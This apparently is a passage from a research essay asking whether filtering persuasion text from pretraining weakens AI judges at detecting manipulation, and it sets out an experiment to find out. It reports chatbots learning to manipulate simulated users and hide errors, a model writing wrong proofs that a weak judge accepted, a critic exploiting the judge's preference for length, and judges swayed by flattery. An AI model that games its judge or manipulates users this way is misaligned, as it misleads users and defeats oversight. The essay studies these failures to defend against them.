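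The calculation treats the writing model's behaviour as fixed, but a model in training adapts to whatever earns a high score. Suppose a manipulative reply gains *g* in rating over an honest one, the detector catches it with probability *p*, and the developer deducts *c* when it does. On average, manipulating changes the score by

*g* − *pc*,

so manipulation pays whenever *p* is less than *g*/*c*.

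With a gain of 0.39 and a penalty of 0.50, the threshold is a detection rate of 78%. If the detector catches 80% of manipulative replies, manipulation loses 0.01 on average, and training discourages it. At 75%, manipulation gains 0.015 on average, and training encourages it.

Strong training can turn this small difference into a large one. Assume that β, the strength of training in Shapira and colleagues' formula, is 100 and that each reply's reward equals the average above. If manipulative replies start at 1% of the total, they shrink to about 0.4% in the first case and grow to about 4.3% in the second. Rewards can come close to such averages in practice. For example, Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from the judge for each answer.

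An average detection rate can also hide a weakness on a single tactic. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cases for each of ten equally common tactics, and filtering lowers its rate on one of them to 30%. Its average falls only to 75%. With the same gain and penalty, each of the other nine tactics still loses 0.01, while the tenth gains 0.24, so training would favour the tenth. A persuasion filter could well cause such an uneven loss, because detectors rely more on pretraining for tactics missing from their labelled examples.

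Raising the penalty to 0.60 would lower the required detection rate to 65%. A detector that catches 75% of manipulation would then be good enough again, though not for the tactic it catches only 30% of the time. A higher penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of sympathetic replies but few blunt ones, the average penalty for a sympathetic reply rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and the chatbot learns to be blunt.

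Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly approving a bad answer does more damage in training than wrongly rejecting a good one, because approval reinforces the flaw while rejection only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where a critic helped, it cut wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed wrongful rejections. This suggests a developer should judge a filtered detector mainly by how much manipulation it misses. False alarms also matter if they fall mostly on one kind of honest reply.

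### What happened when models judged training data

Williams and colleagues tried a form of this screening in 2024. Before each round of training a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones. The researchers tried asking it only whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, giving it written principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but no method was clearly best.

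The judge did well when the harm was obvious. The therapy-like and political conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average. But the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

The judge was worse at catching subtle steering. When the chatbot failed to make a booking, the judge could see the error, and the researchers had told it that users could not see it and that hiding it was deceptive. With screening, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, and the judge often did not flag this.

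General safety tests could not replace a good detector. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and of agreeing with users. Mixing safety examples into the training improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the manipulation.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current judges would probably catch more. It also had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of filtering. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn the kinds of manipulation that a judge fails to recognise. If filtering caused the judge to miss more tactics, the chatbot could learn those too.

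Some newer methods give judges a larger role. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses judges' scores directly as the training reward. One judge rates how helpful a reply is, and another rates its political slant on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The slant part of the reward is 4 points for a balanced reply and 1 point for a reply at either extreme, so mistakenly rating an extreme reply as balanced would quadruple that part.

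Kenton and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how a weaker judge harms training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

The same model then also acted as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the known answers. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but adding a round in which the model answered the critic made up for this.

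These judges were weak at mathematics, which is different from lacking persuasion knowledge. But if the two weaknesses have similar effects, a chatbot would learn to exploit a filtered judge sooner than an unfiltered one, and a critic could delay this only if it recognised the manipulation.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. The critic learned to exploit length during training, so a persuasion filter probably would not have prevented it.

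### Does persuasion knowledge protect a judge?

A judge has to resist persuasion as well as recognise it, and judges with ordinary pretraining don't always resist it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to mathematics problems and asked 14 models to score the solutions. The sentences flattered the judge, for example, or said that an expert had checked the answer. They didn't affect whether the mathematics was right, yet every judge was susceptible, and average scores rose by up to 8%.

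Telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before had the strongest effect, and appeals to pity had the weakest. Larger models were not much more resistant. The appeal to past judgements swayed Qwen2.5-72B more than the 14-billion-parameter version on all six sets of problems. Instructions designed to counter the persuasion only partly reduced its effect.

These models had almost certainly read a great deal about flattery and false authority, so knowing about a tactic was not enough for them to resist it. Filtering might make a judge even easier to sway. It could also make a judge harder to sway, because models may respond to flattery partly by imitating how people respond to it in their training text. Nobody appears to have compared how easily filtered and unfiltered judges are swayed.

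Rhetoric may not be the main problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A judge that accepts any plausible explanation will make mistakes whether or not it can recognise manipulation, so a persuasion filter would probably have little effect on those mistakes.

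Later training can make models harder to sway. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, report a method that reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62% without reducing their general capabilities. A developer might be able to use it on a filtered judge too. But a judge that resists manipulation might also resist good arguments, and debate works only if arguments can change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues may have run into this problem. When they trained a critic using the correct answers, it was slow to learn to convince the judge, and they suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

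## What experiment would answer the question?

Existing methods are enough to measure how a persuasion filter affects detection. Researchers would pretrain several models that differ only in the persuasion text they learned from, check that filtering had made some of them worse at manipulating people, and then test how well each detects manipulation. The hard part is ruling out other explanations for any difference in detection.

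### Five versions of one collection

One model would train on the complete collection and the others on four reduced versions. Here "examples" means actual manipulation, such as scam messages, and "explanations" means descriptions of manipulation and warnings about it.

| Reduced version | Text removed | Compare with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Performed manipulation | Complete | The effect of not seeing manipulation practised |
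| No explanations | Descriptions and warnings | Complete | The effect of not reading how manipulation works |
| Neither | Both | Random cut | The effect of losing persuasion text in particular |
| Random cut | Random text, as much as "neither" loses | Complete | The effect of having less text |

Removing both examples and explanations shows whether either can make up for the loss of the other. Suppose AUROC falls by 1 point without examples, 1 point without explanations and 5 points without either. A developer could then remove one kind with little effect on detection, but not both. If removing both lowered AUROC by only 2 points, each kind would contribute something separate.

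Toxicity filters removed unusually long and well-written documents, and a persuasion filter might do the same. For the random cut, researchers should therefore randomly pick documents that match the filtered ones in length, quality and type of writing.

Researchers also need to keep the rest of the training identical. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same documents in the same order, but for the filtered model it masked the harmful ones, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. In a persuasion experiment, researchers would mask the same amount of harmless text for the random-cut model. They should also stop the models from reading across document boundaries, or the models could still learn from the masked scams.

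The same filter must cover later training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the first 500 billion tokens of pretraining and the last 50 billion. A persuasion experiment would also have to filter the conversations that teach the models to follow instructions.

### Did the filter reduce the skill?

If the filtered models manipulate people as well as the complete model does, their detection scores can't measure the trade-off. A quick check is to measure how well each model predicts new scam messages and new warnings. The no-examples model should be worse than the complete model at predicting the scams but almost as good at predicting the warnings.

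To measure attempts to persuade, researchers could use the public test by Kowal and colleagues. It has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories, and a simulated user whose initial belief in a claim is between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. Another model judges whether each new message tries to persuade the user, and the test counts refusals separately. Researchers could use the 15 strategies in the benchmark by Yue and colleagues to identify which tactics a filtered model still uses.

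Neither test measures how well a model manipulates real people. Jiang and colleagues note that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Simulated users are a poor substitute because they may lack the resistance and irrationality of real ones. Researchers should therefore also have people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading a model's message. The claims would have to be harmless, and the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards how they were manipulated. Each model should write both honest and manipulative appeals, to show whether filtering weakened manipulation specifically or persuasion in general.

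### Four ways to test detection

The simplest test is to ask the model whether a message is manipulative and use the probability of "yes" as the score. A second test adds definitions of common tactics to the prompt. If the definitions close the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, the filtered model mainly lacked the vocabulary.

For the third test, researchers would fine-tune each model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled messages, training it to predict only the labels. This would show how many labels it takes to make up for filtering. If the filtered model needed 10,000 labels to match the complete model trained on 1,000, the developer could compare the price of the extra 9,000 labels with the benefit of the filter.

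In the last test, researchers fit a linear probe to each model's activations. The probe might respond to unfamiliar text rather than manipulation, so they should also run it on harmless text about a subject missing from the training data.

A filtered model could do badly simply because it has seen fewer tasks of this form. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the biological-threat questions, so the gap remained. In a persuasion experiment, researchers could first train every model to label texts for something unrelated, such as the product a review describes.

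They should also repeat the manipulation tests after fine-tuning, because filtered skills can return quickly. In *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to make filtered knowledge harder to restore, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is as much text as 500 messages of 200 tokens each. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, 300 million tokens were not enough. The results may differ because a model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style, which would not help much with exam questions.

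The experiment works only if the complete model can detect manipulation. Rathi and Radford gave exam questions only to their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, because the smaller unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. A persuasion experiment should start with a pilot test of the complete model and move to a larger one if it scores close to 50%.

### What should the messages contain?

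The test needs three sets of manipulative messages. One would use familiar tactics, such as false deadlines and guilt, written by people.

Another test would use unfamiliar tactics. Some should be old tactics that researchers left out of the labelled examples, because the complete model's pretraining data could include descriptions of them and the filtered model's could not. Others should be scams that appeared after researchers assembled the collection, so no model in the experiment could have been trained on descriptions of them.

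The remaining set would come from language models told to pursue a hidden goal. It should include messages written by the experiment's own filtered models, since a filtered detector might share their blind spots.

The difficult innocent messages would be honest attempts to persuade. Each manipulative message should have an honest counterpart that urges the same thing, like the two messages about the boiler service. Both should come with the facts needed to tell them apart, such as the engineer's empty diary.

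Shen and colleagues list existing collections that could supply some of the messages, but note that most come from simulated conversations or debates rather than everyday questions. Any collection may also contain superficial cues that let a model answer correctly without recognizing manipulation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could all answer 32% of the biological-threat questions from the answer choices alone, so they removed those questions. To check for such cues in this experiment, researchers could run a word-count detector on the messages and report separate results for those it gets wrong.

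### How many messages?

The main results would be AUROC and the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The miss rate matters because a monitor that reads millions of innocent messages can't flag many of them. Longpre and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 88.6% to 86.2% with the strictest filter on the Pile. If scores form bell curves of equal width, that fall would raise the miss rate from 73% to 78%.

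Setting the threshold takes many innocent messages. With 1,000, only ten score above it, and the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

To estimate the number of messages needed to compare two models, treat 88.6% and 86.2% as accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If each model judges different messages, the number per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

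The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real fall of this size. The result is about 3,000 messages, or 3,100 with a standard correction for small samples. Comparing AUROC directly requires slightly more, about 1,700 manipulative and 1,700 innocent messages.

Giving both models the same messages is more efficient, because only the messages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If only the complete model is right on 6.2% of messages and only the filtered model is right on 3.8%, about 1,360 messages are enough.

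Unreliable labels raise the number again. If raters agree only as well as those of Gao and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.52, the 3,000 rises to about 9,300 when scoring against a single rater, or about 4,700 when scoring against the majority of three. These numbers apply to each set of messages that needs its own answer.

Each model would get six detection scores (three of them from fine-tuning) on each of three sets of manipulative messages. Comparing any two versions would therefore involve 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance alone. Researchers should choose the most important comparison in advance. A good choice would be "neither" against the random cut on unfamiliar tactics, after fine-tuning on 10,000 labels.

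### Why train each version more than once?

Testing more messages gives a more precise score for one model, but another model trained on the same text might score differently because training involves random choices, such as the model's starting parameters. A number called the seed determines these choices. Minder and colleagues used one seed and could not tell whether a small drop in some models' abilities was due to chance.

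Suppose the scores of models trained on the same text with different seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance alone would produce a gap of 2.4 points or more between two models in about one comparison in eleven, however many messages they judged. Four runs of each version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a real 2.4-point gap. Nobody knows how much detection of manipulation varies between seeds, so researchers should first train several complete models to measure it.

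### What would it cost?

In *Deep Ignorance*, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 15,600 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or five days on 128 chips. Filtering added less than 1%. Computing needs grow roughly in proportion to parameters times training tokens, so these figures allow a rough estimate for smaller models.

The contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. The released models came from four main runs and eight shorter final stages, which together would have taken about 68,000 chip hours. That works out to $7 per chip hour, a price that also covers any failed or unreleased runs. The lower estimates in the table assume a rental price of $3 per chip hour and no wasted runs.

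| Model size and training text | Chip hours per run | 20 runs at $3 per hour | 20 runs at $7 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 700 | $42,000 | $99,000 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 6,200 | $370,000 | $870,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 15,600 | $940,000 | $2.2 million |

Twenty runs would cover five versions with four seeds each. The smallest models are affordable, but an effect might not show up in them. For example, when Minder and colleagues added short moral reflections to the pretraining text, risky choices in moral dilemmas fell by about 2 points in their smaller model and 18 in their larger one, compared with ordinary pretraining.

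A sensible compromise would be 20 small runs plus one large run each for the complete, "neither" and random-cut versions, which would cost between $180,000 and $430,000. The labelled messages could add a lot to that, since the biological-threat test in *Deep Ignorance* belongs to a set of tests and texts that cost over $200,000 to make.

### A cheaper first step

Researchers could begin by testing existing models. The closest match is the pair by Minder and colleagues at EPFL DLAB, a Swiss research lab, which comes in two sizes. The lab has released both the base models and the versions that follow instructions. The smaller filtered model, dlab-spp's *filtered-1.7b-base*, comes with ten snapshots from training, which researchers could use to find when a gap in detection appears. That model's licence was still to be finalised. The larger unfiltered model is dlab-spp's *vanilla-3b-base*.

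This filter targeted harmful text in general, using a classifier by Maini and colleagues. Their categories of harm include fraud, deception and disinformation, so the filter probably removed some manipulative text. The lab has published the documents' safety scores, so researchers could check how much.

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models. The final model is public as locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, but it was also trained on rewritten pages and refusals, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compared versions from this series and tested whether they could recognise refusals in their own answers. A similar study could test whether these models recognise manipulation.

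Two other groups of models would help interpret the results. The *Deep Ignorance* models, whose training text was filtered to remove material on biological threats, should detect manipulation about as well as their unfiltered counterpart. If they don't, filtering affects detection for reasons unrelated to persuasion. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained the same way on each of eight ordinary text collections. Comparing their detection scores would show how much ordinary changes in training text affect detection.

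These tests would take little computing, and existing collections could supply the messages. A clear gap between the models by Minder and colleagues would be a good reason to fund the full experiment, though the removal of other harmful text could have caused it. Finding no gap would be less informative, because the filter may have left most manipulation in the training data.

### How to read the results

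Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss in detection they would accept, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Reliably detecting a 1-point drop would take about 16,500 messages per model if each model judged a different set of messages. The possible results below assume enough messages and training runs to tell a real difference from chance.

| Result | What it would imply |
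|---|---|
| Filtered models manipulate as well as the complete model | The filter failed, and the detection scores can't settle the question |
| Manipulation falls, but detection doesn't | The worry is unfounded for models of this size |
| Detection falls as much with the random cut as with "neither" | The loss comes from having less text, so other good writing could make up for it |
| Detection falls, but definitions or 1,000 labels restore it | Filtering adds a modest expense |
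| The gap closes for familiar tactics but not for unfamiliar ones | Labels repair only what they cover, so the detector should be unfiltered or get new labels regularly |
| A gap remains for all tactics after 10,000 labels | Manipulation behaves like toxicity, and developers should keep detectors unfiltered |
| A probe finds no gap, but the model's own answers show one | The model represents the difference but doesn't use it, so better prompts or training may help |
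| Removing examples reduces manipulation but not detection, while removing explanations reduces detection | Developers should filter out examples and keep the explanations |
| Removing either kind of text does little, but removing both weakens detection | Each kind can replace the other, so developers should keep at least one |
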